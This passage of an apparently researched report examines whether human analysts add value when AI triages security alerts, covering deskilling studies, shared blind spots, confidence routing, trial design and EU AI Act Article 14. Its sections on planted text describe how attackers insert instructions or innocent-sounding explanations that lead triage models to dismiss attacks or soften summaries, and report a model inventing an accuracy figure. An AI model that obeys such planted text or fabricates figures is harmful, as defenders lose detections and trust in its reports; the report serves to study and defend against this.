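The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, and their unaided performance afterwards was about the same as before, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' unaided performance also barely changed. However, the trial can't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about five points. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

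Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that deskilling may be temporary. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on some patients and not others. A SOC is more like the Polish centres, because its analysts check verdicts while AI remains part of their daily work.

Even a moderate loss of skill could remove most of the benefit of review. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and an analyst reverses 2% of its right verdicts and half of its wrong ones. Together they are right 95.6% of the time. If the share of wrong verdicts the analyst corrects fell by a fifth, about the same relative decline as in Poland, their accuracy would drop to 95.1%, only 0.1 percentage points above the AI alone.

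Whether triage skill would decline in the same way is uncertain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the evidence from endoscopy contested, and an endoscopist looks for visible growths, while an analyst has to find evidence and reason about it. Aviation may be a closer parallel. The same paper cites research showing that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Triage depends on this kind of thinking. Endoscopists also still examine every patient, while analysts may never see the alerts that AI closes.

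### Learning to program with AI

Experiments with programmers provide better evidence about whether people acquire a skill in the first place. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant, using a programming library that was new to all of them. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged about 50%, while the others averaged roughly 65%. The assistant group had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

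The gap between programmers who used AI and those who didn't was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is probably the tested skill closest to checking an AI's verdict. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned. But they took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure skill after months of work.

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed results from 55 students who wrote short programs with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs, compared with 69% for the search group, but remembered less about them. Its recall was 41% immediately afterwards and 39% two days later, compared with 53% and 52% for the search group. Since both groups forgot at about the same rate, the ChatGPT group seems to have learned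 less to begin with. But some of the questions were about details of the code students had submitted, so part of the gap may reflect memory of that code and not general skill.

Other results are mixed. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17 in which practising with an AI code generator made no significant difference to test scores, immediately or a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials, some of which found gains and others losses. In one trial with about 1,000 high-school students, a GPT-4 tutor improved performance on practice problems but lowered later unaided exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. In another trial, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided scores, and most of the gain remained after a week.

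The results suggest that people learn less when AI does the thinking for them. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the seven programmers who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while the four who had the AI write all their code averaged 39%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to learn. The trial that compared hints with solutions is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the type of help each group received.

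A junior analyst who receives finished verdicts is more like the programmers who delegated their code. But a programmer sees when code fails, while an analyst who closes an alert about a real attack may never learn of the mistake. Unaided triage may therefore teach less than unaided programming, so analysts would lose less learning by using AI.

### When AI helps analysts learn

AI could also supply some of the feedback that triage lacks. In one trial that Fan reviews, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved greatly on most measures. A SOC could ask a junior analyst for a verdict and then have the AI point out evidence she missed, although she would also learn the AI's mistakes if nobody checked its feedback.

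Some SOCs already use AI for training. A practitioner interviewed by Thurner and colleagues said their organisation used a language model to train new employees, especially at an Indian office with high turnover. The interviews also covered a badge system that certifies analysts' skills and generates new exercises, so analysts can't pass by memorising old questions. In Tariq and colleagues' experiment, people who began with a chatbot later did better alone, but only within a single session.

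Less triage also leaves time for other work. In the Swimlane survey, 35% of respondents said they had more time to investigate complex threats. Those investigations may well teach analysts more than triaging the same phishing email again, but they are less likely to teach what harmless activity looks like. Analysts need to know that when they recheck alerts the AI closed, so they can become more skilled overall and still get worse at rechecking.

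### Practising without the AI

A SOC has less reason to pay for practice as its AI improves. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that chooses how much human skill to maintain alongside an automated checker. Skill adds less when the checker is good, so the organisation maintains less of it. The table shows the share of errors detected in the paper's simulation.

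| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| More informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures depend on assumed costs and rates of skill loss. The organisation with the better checker still misses fewer errors over the long run, so letting skills decline can be a sensible choice, but not if the failures coincide with serious attacks. Retraining after a failure may also come too late. If people lose 10% of their skill in each period and training takes four periods to have any effect, they must start with 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above it throughout.

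Some industries require practice for this reason. Gan and Gan describe US rules under which reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. The operators also take an annual operating test. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules requiring people who check AI to do a minimum amount of unaided work, take regular tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision if they fall short.

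A SOC could do this by giving analysts some alerts without the AI's verdict and planting simulated attacks among them. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) tried a related exercise with 917 programming students, planting bugs in correct AI-written code. Students often fixed the bugs by editing the code themselves, and many called the exercise useful practice. But they knew from failed tests that something was wrong, whereas an analyst has to notice an attack without such a signal.

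Tests should record false alarms as well as missed attacks, because an analyst can catch every planted attack by escalating everything. A standard measure that combines the two is

*d′* = *z*(share of attacks caught) − *z*(share of harmless alerts flagged),

where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. An analyst who catches 80% of attacks and flags 20% of harmless alerts has a *d′* of about 1.7. If she later catches only 70% but flags just 5% of harmless alerts, her *d′* rises to about 2.2. She misses more attacks because she has become more reluctant to raise an alarm, not because she is worse at telling attacks from harmless activity. More practice at recognising attacks might not help her, but a lower threshold for escalation would.

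Measuring one analyst's skill takes a long time. Suppose she triages two alerts per shift without AI, which takes about half an hour at the university SOC's manual pace, and one in five is a planted attack. Working five shifts a week, she would need 50 weeks to see 100 planted attacks. By then she would also have judged about 400 harmless alerts, but the standard error of her *d′* would still be about 0.16, too large to detect a small decline. Ten analysts together would see 100 planted attacks in five weeks, so a SOC could detect a decline across the team much sooner than in any one person. The results would cover only the kinds of attack the SOC planted.

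## What changes when attackers adapt

When a SOC tests its analysts, it chooses which attacks to plant, but real attackers have a strong incentive to use the ones it handles worst. The last premise of the argument for human review is that attackers cannot cause the AI and the analyst to make the same mistake.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose an AI triages every alert and an analyst rechecks the ones it dismisses. Then

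chance that an attack passes = AI's miss rate × analyst's miss rate on attacks the AI dismissed.

If an analyst and an AI each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the analyst misses half of the attacks that the AI dismissed, 5% get past both, even though she may still miss only 10% of attacks overall. This can happen because the same attacks are hard for both, or because she sees the AI's verdict and trusts it, as analysts often seemed to do in Microsoft's phishing trial.

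The 5% is also an average, and an attacker can choose a type of attack that succeeds more often than average. Suppose attacks come in five equally common types, and both the AI and the analyst are bad at spotting one of them, logins with a stolen password.

| Attack type | AI misses | Analyst misses, of those the AI dismissed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four other types | 5% | 20% | 1% |
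| Stolen-password logins | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| All attacks | 10% | 50% | 5% |

An attacker who uses only stolen passwords gets past both 21% of the time, about four times the average rate. With three independent attempts, the attacker would get through at least once about half the time.

Of every 100 stolen-password attacks, the analyst still catches nine that the AI missed, compared with four of every 100 attacks of another type, because the AI misses more of the stolen-password attacks. A weakness shared by the AI and the analyst makes a SOC less safe than its average performance suggests, but review becomes pointless only if attackers find something that analysts almost never catch once the AI has dismissed it.

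Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found a much larger gap between attack types in a simulation modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. A complete detection system with AI triage at the end caught 61% of attacks. It caught 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types its rules were tuned to detect, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the types Canale had held back. All of these misses happened before triage, so neither an AI nor an analyst would have had an alert to judge.

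AI triage also did worse on unfamiliar attacks. Canale trained a small language model on past alerts in eight ways, and every version dismissed alerts about unfamiliar attacks more often than alerts about familiar ones. The best version dismissed 13% of the unfamiliar group and 2% of the familiar group. But two thirds of the alerts in the unfamiliar group were about one kind of attack, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

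Attackers seem to move towards whatever works. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions, which Kutscher attributes to better automated controls, while phone phishing rose to 11%. The security vendor CrowdStrike (2026) counted twice as many phone-phishing intrusions in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. An agent that triages reported emails cannot stop phone phishing, however accurate it is.

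### When one tool trusts another

Adding a second layer helps less if it relies on what the first one reports. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with language models that audit code for security flaws. Each model read a function (a short piece of a program) along with notes from an automated code-analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others falsely indicated that the code contained a safety check or that one was missing. The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

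False assurances reduced accuracy much more than false warnings did. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes, but 64% with false assurances about the same operations. False assurances significantly reduced detection in five of the 11 configurations, by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, and the DeepSeek model cleared more of the repaired functions after a false warning (79%) than after true notes (67%), apparently because it searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

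The model could have caught most of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao explicitly asked it to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings. During an ordinary audit, it disputed false warnings in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. The model seems to start searching when told that something is missing, but stop when told that it is present.

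Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but the gain on new code was small and could have been due to chance. Checking the claims in a separate step, then showing the auditor which ones the code contradicted, worked better. In a test planned in advance, this raised one model's detection from 54% to 66%. A second model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

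Auditing a short function differs from triaging an alert, and the researchers invented the false notes. But analysts in the phishing trial showed a similar pattern. The agent's wrong dismissals swayed them far more than its false alarms did. If a SOC passes one tool's "harmless" verdict to an AI, and the AI's verdict to an analyst, the AI and the analyst may therefore both depend on the first tool being right.

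### Text planted for an AI to read

Attackers write some of the evidence that a SOC examines, such as the text of an email or the web address in a request. A language model reads that text together with its instructions, so an attacker can try to influence the model's verdict. Researchers call this prompt injection.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured the effect of planted text on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using artificial logs. Averaged over several kinds of planted text and three tasks, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence, which limited the model to a few fixed outputs. Incident summaries were easier to corrupt than verdicts, with average success rates of 38% and 21% without defences.

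Corrupted summaries directly threaten the fourth premise. They often left out the attack or played it down without calling the activity harmless, so a filter that checked only for wrong verdicts would have missed them. An analyst who read the summary instead of the logs would make the same mistake.

Newer models resist planted text better, but not completely. In Canale's simulation, planted instructions that stayed fixed almost never worked. An automated attacker that saw each verdict and tried again did better by planting plausible innocent explanations for its activity. Google's small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite dismissed 56% of the attacks within the attacker's first eight attempts. The more capable Gemini 4 dismissed 17% after one attempt and still 17% after four. These figures exclude attacks that the models had already dismissed without planted text (19 of 46 for flash-lite and 4 of 28 for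 Gemini 4).

The test favoured the attacker, since an intruder usually can't see how a SOC has classified an alert. Most attempts backfired, leading the models to call the activity malicious more than 80% of the time, so an attacker who experiments on a live system is likely to attract attention. But an explanation that sounds reasonable to an AI may also sound reasonable to an analyst, unlike an odd instruction buried in a log.

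The most effective defence limited what the AI could decide. When the two Gemini models judged every alert, they removed about 90% of false alarms but also lost 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected. Canale then added a fixed policy that sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts and let the AI close others only if it was at least 90% confident.

The complete system, which also had better detection rules, detected 127 attacks in three simulated periods. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of what the AI concluded. Gemini 4 filtered out none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The automated attacker then tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time.

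Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but each attack had raised at least one other alert that stayed open. This was partly luck, as the model missed four attacks in three new simulated periods. The defence therefore depends on attacks leaving several traces, and a stealthy intruder may leave only one.

### Floods of alerts

An attacker can also try to bury a real alert among harmless ones. In the earlier example, three analysts spending ten minutes on each alert could check 108 of the 600 alerts in a shift, or 18%. If an attacker set off another 1,800 harmless alerts, the analysts could check only 4.5% of the queue.

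AI is a good defence against volume because it doesn't tire. If it escalated 5% of the 2,400 alerts, analysts would receive 120 and could check 90% of them. But an attacker could choose decoys that the AI tends to escalate. If it escalated half of the 1,800 decoys, analysts would receive about 930 alerts and could check only 12% of them.

No experiment among these sources measured how analysts respond to a deliberate flood of alerts, so the evidence is indirect. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who face long streams of uninformative alerts cope by skimming them or suppressing whole categories, which leaves blind spots that a skilled attacker can use. In Canale's simulation, one system limited to ten false alarms a day caught 62% of attacks, but only 32% when the number of users and the amount of traffic increased tenfold.

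Automated systems, like tired analysts, can miss attacks when harmless events are frequent. One of Canale's detectors gave less weight to signals that fired often, which kept false alarms low. When 300 harmless new programs appeared each day, it gave new programs little weight, and its recall for attacks that used one fell from 70% to 5%. A separate classifier that examined the programs caught 95%. A second check, by a person or a machine, is more likely to keep working under these conditions if it relies on different evidence.

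### Activity that looks routine

Many intruders avoid raising alerts. In 2025, 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malicious software, according to TechFinitive's *CrowdStrike’s 2026 Global Threat Report*. An intruder who logs in with a real account and uses the company's own tools leaves records much like an employee's.

Companies' own use of AI is making it easier for attackers to go unnoticed. Coding agents run commands, read stored passwords and download software, which can look like the start of an intrusion. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) describes about 73,000 alerts set off by AI tools. The monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026, although such alerts were still only 0.43% of the total. Of the 73,000, 94.1% were noise and 0.02%, or about 15, were real attacks. Analysts and AI systems that learn to dismiss these alerts will usually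 be right, but both will miss an intruder who behaves like a coding agent.

This kind of disguise can work for a long time. Kutscher reports that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. In 48% of investigations, the organisation first learned of the intrusion from someone outside.

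Better detection can expose some of this activity. In Canale's simulation, 39 large data thefts that showed up in only one log escaped every system that kept false alarms manageable. Neither people nor AI could have found these thefts through triage, because the systems raised no alerts for them. Comparing each account's activity with its own normal level at that hour revealed 29 of them without adding false alarms. Canale designed this check after seeing what had escaped, so it may work less well against other thefts.

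### Attack speed and approval delay

Even an analyst who recognises an attack may do so too late. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in February that the average breakout time for criminal groups, from first access to spreading to other machines, was 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one 2026 case, a group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

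Criminal groups that break into networks often hand over access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. According to Mandiant, the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Google Cloud (2026) says this "renders traditional, human-speed triage obsolete".

The hand-off between attack groups became faster largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in, and the hand-off time does not measure how soon the second group does any damage. Human review is too slow to stop a five-minute theft, but when an intruder stays for two weeks, noticing the attack at all matters far more than approving a response quickly.

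Canale simulated responses to 73 attacks with and without human review of every alert.

| | Analyst reviews every alert | AI acts on confident verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Alerts for people to review per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | None | 16, of which 2 hit harmless activity |

The analyst's median time is almost the same as the average breakout time, so review would often come too late to confine an intruder to one machine. This comparison is rough because Canale assumed the review delays. The AI was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks, partly because it closed alerts about real attacks. A SOC could prevent this by letting the AI isolate machines but not close alerts.

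Real automatic responses can be much faster. Microsoft describes an attack at the company QNET in which Microsoft's software cut a computer off from the network 128 seconds after the first alert. This is the vendor's own example, and according to its timeline, the user had opened the malicious file between one and 53 minutes before that alert.

Whether to act without approval depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm a mistake does. If *p* is the share of automatic actions that hit real attacks, acting at once is worthwhile when

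*p* × harm avoided by not waiting > (1 − *p*) × harm of a wrong shutdown.

Microsoft says it isolates devices only at 99% precision. At that level, waiting is better only if a wrong action does more than 99 times as much harm as an immediate response prevents. In Canale's simulation, where 14 of 16 actions were right, the threshold was seven times. The harm from wrongly isolating an employee's laptop for an hour may fall below both thresholds, while the harm from wrongly shutting down a hospital's main server may exceed both. Microsoft automatically isolates only workstations, for a limited time, and lets analysts reverse the isolation.

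A precision of 99% is also an average, and attackers can cause false alarms as well as missed detections. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a SANS Institute warning that an attacker could turn Microsoft's automatic response against an organisation and disable all of its user accounts. Microsoft advises customers to keep the feature on and adjust it for different groups of devices, according to daily.dev. Requiring human approval slows the response, but it gives someone a chance to question an action that would lock out the whole company.

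### What analysts know that attackers don't

Supporters of human review can reply that an attacker may study an AI product but can't easily learn what a particular analyst knows. If someone has written in a log that a colleague authorised unusual work, the analyst can ask that colleague. She may grow suspicious if she sees the same excuse twice. An AI can be more predictable. When Canale ran one triage stage twice, each of the 169 alerts got the same verdict both times, so a disguise that worked once would probably work again. Gemini 4 was less consistent.

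There is good evidence, notably from the university SOC, that analysts have useful local knowledge. But analysts there used it to dismiss harmless alerts, which is a different task from catching an attack that the AI has dismissed. They never overturned one of the AI's "benign" verdicts.

AI can also use some of this context. When Canale withheld information about users' roles, working hours and devices from flash-lite, the share of attacks it kept during triage fell from 30% to 21%. Connecting an AI to such records narrows the analyst's advantage, although the AI will still lack information that colleagues share only in conversation.

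People have weaknesses too. In the phone calls that Mandiant and CrowdStrike describe, attackers persuade employees, including IT help-desk staff with plenty of local knowledge. Security analysts may be warier, but a confident explanation from someone who appears to be a colleague could mislead them as well.

The best evidence for analysts' suspicion comes from the phishing trial, where analysts reversed about half of the agent's wrong dismissals. But those mistakes were planted, and nobody had designed the emails to fool both the agent and a person. A direct test would let the same attackers adapt first to an AI alone and then to the AI with an analyst, and count how many attacks got through each time. The experiments by Canale and by Pandey and Bhujang included no analysts, so they can't show how much harder a person makes the attacker's job.

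## How to divide the work, and what oversight rules can expect

SOCs have to divide the work between analysts and AI now, even though nobody has measured how much an analyst adds against an attacker who adapts. The table compares five designs, but no trial has tested them all against each other.

| Design | What it needs to succeed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts confirm what the AI flags | An AI that misses few attacks, and analysts who rarely dismiss real ones | Microsoft's phishing trial |
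| Analysts audit a random sample of what the AI closes | Enough missed attacks among the closed alerts for a sample to contain some | Calculations from benchmark results |
| Analyst and AI judge independently, then combine verdicts | Different mistakes, time for an analyst to judge every alert, and a good way to settle disagreements | Medical diagnosis study, with weaker results on other tasks |
| AI passes uncertain alerts to analysts | Confidence that is lower when the AI is wrong | Mixed, and mostly from outside security |
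| Analysts occasionally steer an agent | A sign that the agent has gone wrong, and a way to check the result | Five challenges from one student contest |

### Reviewing what the AI flags or closes

Organisations with too few staff often have people review only what a model flags. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes the same arrangement in fraud detection. In the phishing trial, this kind of review was worthwhile only when false alarms greatly outnumbered attacks among the flagged emails, or when a missed attack did little harm.

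The same trade-off applies to AIDA, the triage system built by Tsegai and colleagues, which flagged 218 attacks and 12 harmless alerts. If analysts overrode those verdicts at the rates seen in the phishing trial, they would dismiss 26 of the attacks and remove only five or six false alarms. But if one alert in 1,000 were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, they would remove about 46 false alarms for each attack they dismissed. A SOC could dismiss fewer attacks by requiring a second analyst to agree before anyone closes a flagged alert.

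Random audits of closed alerts have a different weakness. Missed attacks are so rare that they are hard to find. Of the 1,017 alerts AIDA closed, seven were attacks. An auditor who rechecked 100 of the closed alerts at random would find no missed attacks about half the time. If one alert in 1,000 were an attack, about one closed alert in 32,000 would be a missed attack. An auditor who rechecked 50 closed alerts a day would then need about 21 months, on average, to find one.

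A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the AI catches most attacks. If 300 randomly chosen closures contain no attack, up to 1% of all closures could still be missed attacks, or 100 in every 10,000. Audits are better at revealing common mistakes, such as the AI closing a whole category of alerts without investigating after a rule change.

Auditors can find more missed attacks per alert checked by concentrating on alerts that an AI agent closed without finding any records. For the five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, 18% of these alerts were attacks, compared with about 9% of the other alerts the agents closed. A SOC would still need some random checks to find the attacks missed among those other alerts.

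### Independent verdicts and steering

When the analyst and the AI judge independently, someone has to settle their disagreements. In the phishing trial, the control group's error rates imply that an analyst and the agent would have disagreed on about 35 of every 100 emails. Escalating all of these emails would catch nearly every attack but raise many false alarms. Sending them to a second analyst would mean investigating about a third of the queue twice.

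Results from AIDA suggest that whoever argues against a verdict should not also make the final decision. In a test with 300 alerts, the complete system raised one false alarm. When Tsegai and colleagues removed the judge agent and let the critic decide, the system raised nine, though it also caught one more attack. These were AI agents, so the result may not apply to people, but a SOC could try giving disagreements to someone who had argued for neither side.

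Steering takes less of analysts' time because they step in only when an agent needs help. In the student contest, a few hints helped an agent solve two of the five challenges it had failed, but its developers already knew which ones those were. An agent that wrongly closes an alert doesn't look stuck, so an analyst needs some other reason to step in.

One reason could be too narrow a search. In AIDA's test on a second recorded attack, the only missed alert came from a scan in which the intruder tried many web addresses. The first agent searched for just one address, which appeared only once, so it found nothing but the original alert. The other two agents agreed to close the alert. An analyst who noticed the narrow search could have asked for other requests from the same source, which might have revealed the scan. AIDA keeps a record of its searches that would let an analyst check this, but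 Tsegai and colleagues did not test how analysts would use it.

### Routing by confidence

Routing by confidence is meant to send analysts the alerts on which the AI is most likely to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, model the decision in a way that a SOC could apply as follows:

1. The AI gives a verdict and estimates the probability *p* that it is right.
2. The SOC decides what a human review costs (*r*) and what acting on a wrong verdict costs (*e*).
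3. The expected cost of acting without review is (1 − *p*) × *e*.
4. If that is more than *r*, an analyst reviews the verdict. This happens when *p* is below 1 − *r* ÷ *e*.

If a review costs $50 and wrongly closing an alert costs $5,000 on average, an analyst should review any closure the AI is less than 99% sure of. Wrongly flagging an alert costs much less, so flagged alerts need a lower confidence threshold.

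This model assumes the reviewer is always right. If analysts caught only half of the wrong closures they reviewed, a review would be worth $50 only when the chance of a mistake was at least 2%. The threshold would fall to 98%, or lower if analysts also reopened harmless alerts. So a SOC whose analysts are less reliable should send them fewer alerts.

Chowdhury and Tanvir's triage display illustrates a common mistake in setting the threshold. It recommends escalating any alert with at least a 9% chance of being an attack, and it also escalates "high uncertainty" alerts below that threshold. But it defines high uncertainty as a 45% to 55% chance of an attack, so the second rule never applies. The alerts that most need a second look are those near the 9% threshold.

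Even with the right threshold, routing fails if the AI is overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence averaged 88% while their accuracy was 79%, and that overconfidence grew as questions became harder. In the example above, an AI whose stated confidence was nine points too high would close alerts when it had a 10% chance of being wrong. The SOC would save a $50 review but accept an expected loss of $500 on each alert.

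A SOC can correct a consistent bias in an AI's confidence by comparing how confident the AI was in the past with how often it was right. The SOC should do this separately for each type of alert, because opposite biases can cancel out in an overall average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by 27 on some decisions about toxic comments.

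Correcting an AI's average confidence won't help a SOC choose which alerts to review if the AI is just as confident when it is wrong. For example, an AI that reports 95% confidence in every verdict and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which verdicts are more likely to be wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in right and wrong answers. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which asked models to guess writers' ages, confidence was uninformative or misleading for five of six models. Guessing ages is very different from triaging alerts, but a SOC should test whether an AI's confidence is informative before relying on it.

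Suppose an AI wrongly closes 20 attacks and is at least 99% confident about 16 of them. If analysts reviewed only the cases where its confidence was below 99%, they would see four of the 20. If they recognised half of those, they would catch two.

AIDA's missed attacks show the same problem. AIDA's critic rates how strongly the evidence counts against each proposed verdict, from 0 to 1. The rating was 0.2 or lower for every verdict that stood, including all seven missed attacks in the main test. It was 0.8 or higher for 31 verdicts, all false alarms that the judge then corrected. If the SOC had sent analysts only the alerts with high ratings, the analysts would have reviewed 31 alerts that AIDA had already got right and none of the attacks it missed.

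Models can learn to follow a threshold for asking for help more easily than they can learn to tell when they are wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions on topics such as hotel bookings and loans, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was. Some models were as likely to act as to ask for help when the rule was only about 54% accurate, while others still preferred to ask when it was above 90%. GPT-5-mini correctly chose whether to ask in 65% of cases, which rose to 87% when it was told how serious a mistake would be and allowed to reason for longer.

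Further training taught another model to make this choice almost perfectly. But when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned to do the calculation but not to estimate its own accuracy, so a SOC would have to measure that by testing the AI on alerts with known answers, then supply the figure.

A SOC can also route alerts by risk, as the fixed policy in Canale's simulation did. This protects against confident mistakes on the alerts the policy covers, but someone has to decide in advance which alerts are high-risk.

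### A test that an organisation could run

A SOC can find out which design suits it by giving the same alerts to analysts alone, the AI alone and the two together. The analysts who judge an alert with the AI should not be the ones who judge it without, because someone who has already investigated it will remember the answer. The team should work as it would in practice. For example, if analysts would normally see only flagged alerts, every attack that the AI closes counts as missed. So does any attack that nobody has time to investigate.

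Ndichu and colleagues classified only a small subset of the 87 core studies in their survey as evidence from production or the field. They recommend testing AI on alerts newer than its training data and reporting how its performance changes over time.

The alerts should include planted attacks, since nobody knows how many real ones the SOC has missed. The planted attacks should vary, because 100 versions of the same break-in provide much less information than 100 different ones. They should also be about as rare as real attacks, so that analysts don't become more watchful than usual. With 100 planted attacks and a base rate of 1%, the test needs 10,000 alerts. At the speeds measured in the university SOC, investigating all of them once by hand and once with AI would take about 4,300 analyst hours.

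Planting the attacks in the live queue over several months is cheaper. The SOC can save the AI's verdict on each alert before an analyst sees it, which provides the AI-alone arm at almost no extra cost. It can also give a second analyst a copy of each planted attack without the AI's verdict, mixed with enough ordinary alerts to keep attacks rare. Someone must keep a list of the planted attacks so that nobody shuts down a real system in response.

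Even 100 attacks give only a rough estimate of recall. If a team catches 90 of them, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.059,

or about six percentage points either way. The Wilson interval, a more accurate method that Tsegai and colleagues use, runs from 83% to 94%. Halving the margin takes four times as many attacks, so a margin of three points needs nearly 400.

A test can detect smaller differences if it compares the AI and the team on the same attacks. Suppose that in 100 attacks, the team catches five that the AI alone missed and misses two that the AI alone caught. The team's recall is three points higher, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. With 400 attacks and the same proportions, the split would be 20 to 8, and under the same assumption, one at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.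 A small SOC could pool its results with those of other SOCs that use the same tool, although analysts and local conditions would differ.

Before anyone sees the results, the SOC should write down how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm and what an hour of analysts' time costs. Otherwise, someone who favours a particular design can choose values that make it score best. The SOC should repeat the test after several months with new attacks, because the AI and the analysts' trust and skill may have changed. Comparing how analysts working without AI performed in each round would also show whether their own skill had declined.

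### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

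The provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The second of these points refers explicitly to automation bias, which is unusual for a law. But being aware of the bias may not be enough to prevent it. Analysts in the phishing trial knew how often the agent was wrong and still accepted many of its mistakes. Article 14 calls for effective oversight but sets no minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch and no method for testing overseers.

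Article 14 also doesn't generally require a person to review every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control. This resembles the design in which people judge independently, except that Article 14 doesn't require them to decide before seeing the AI's answer.

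These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

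Most SOC tools will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure is high-risk, but the Act's introductory text excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies AI that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks and alerts security staff as not high-risk, partly because it operates separately from the systems that control the grid. A tool that could itself shut down those control systems would be harder to classify.

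McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that a SOC tool could still count as high-risk for another reason. Software that scores employees' behaviour to find insiders who steal data might be one example. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high-risk AI implications for the workplace* reports that AI which systematically evaluates workers is likely to be high-risk, with exceptions such as monitoring that the law requires. The Commission's guidelines are a draft from May 2026, and even the final version will not be binding, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

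### Green's case against relying on human oversight

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that rules like these expect too much of people. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, while others call for "meaningful" human review. His argument runs as follows:

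1. These policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
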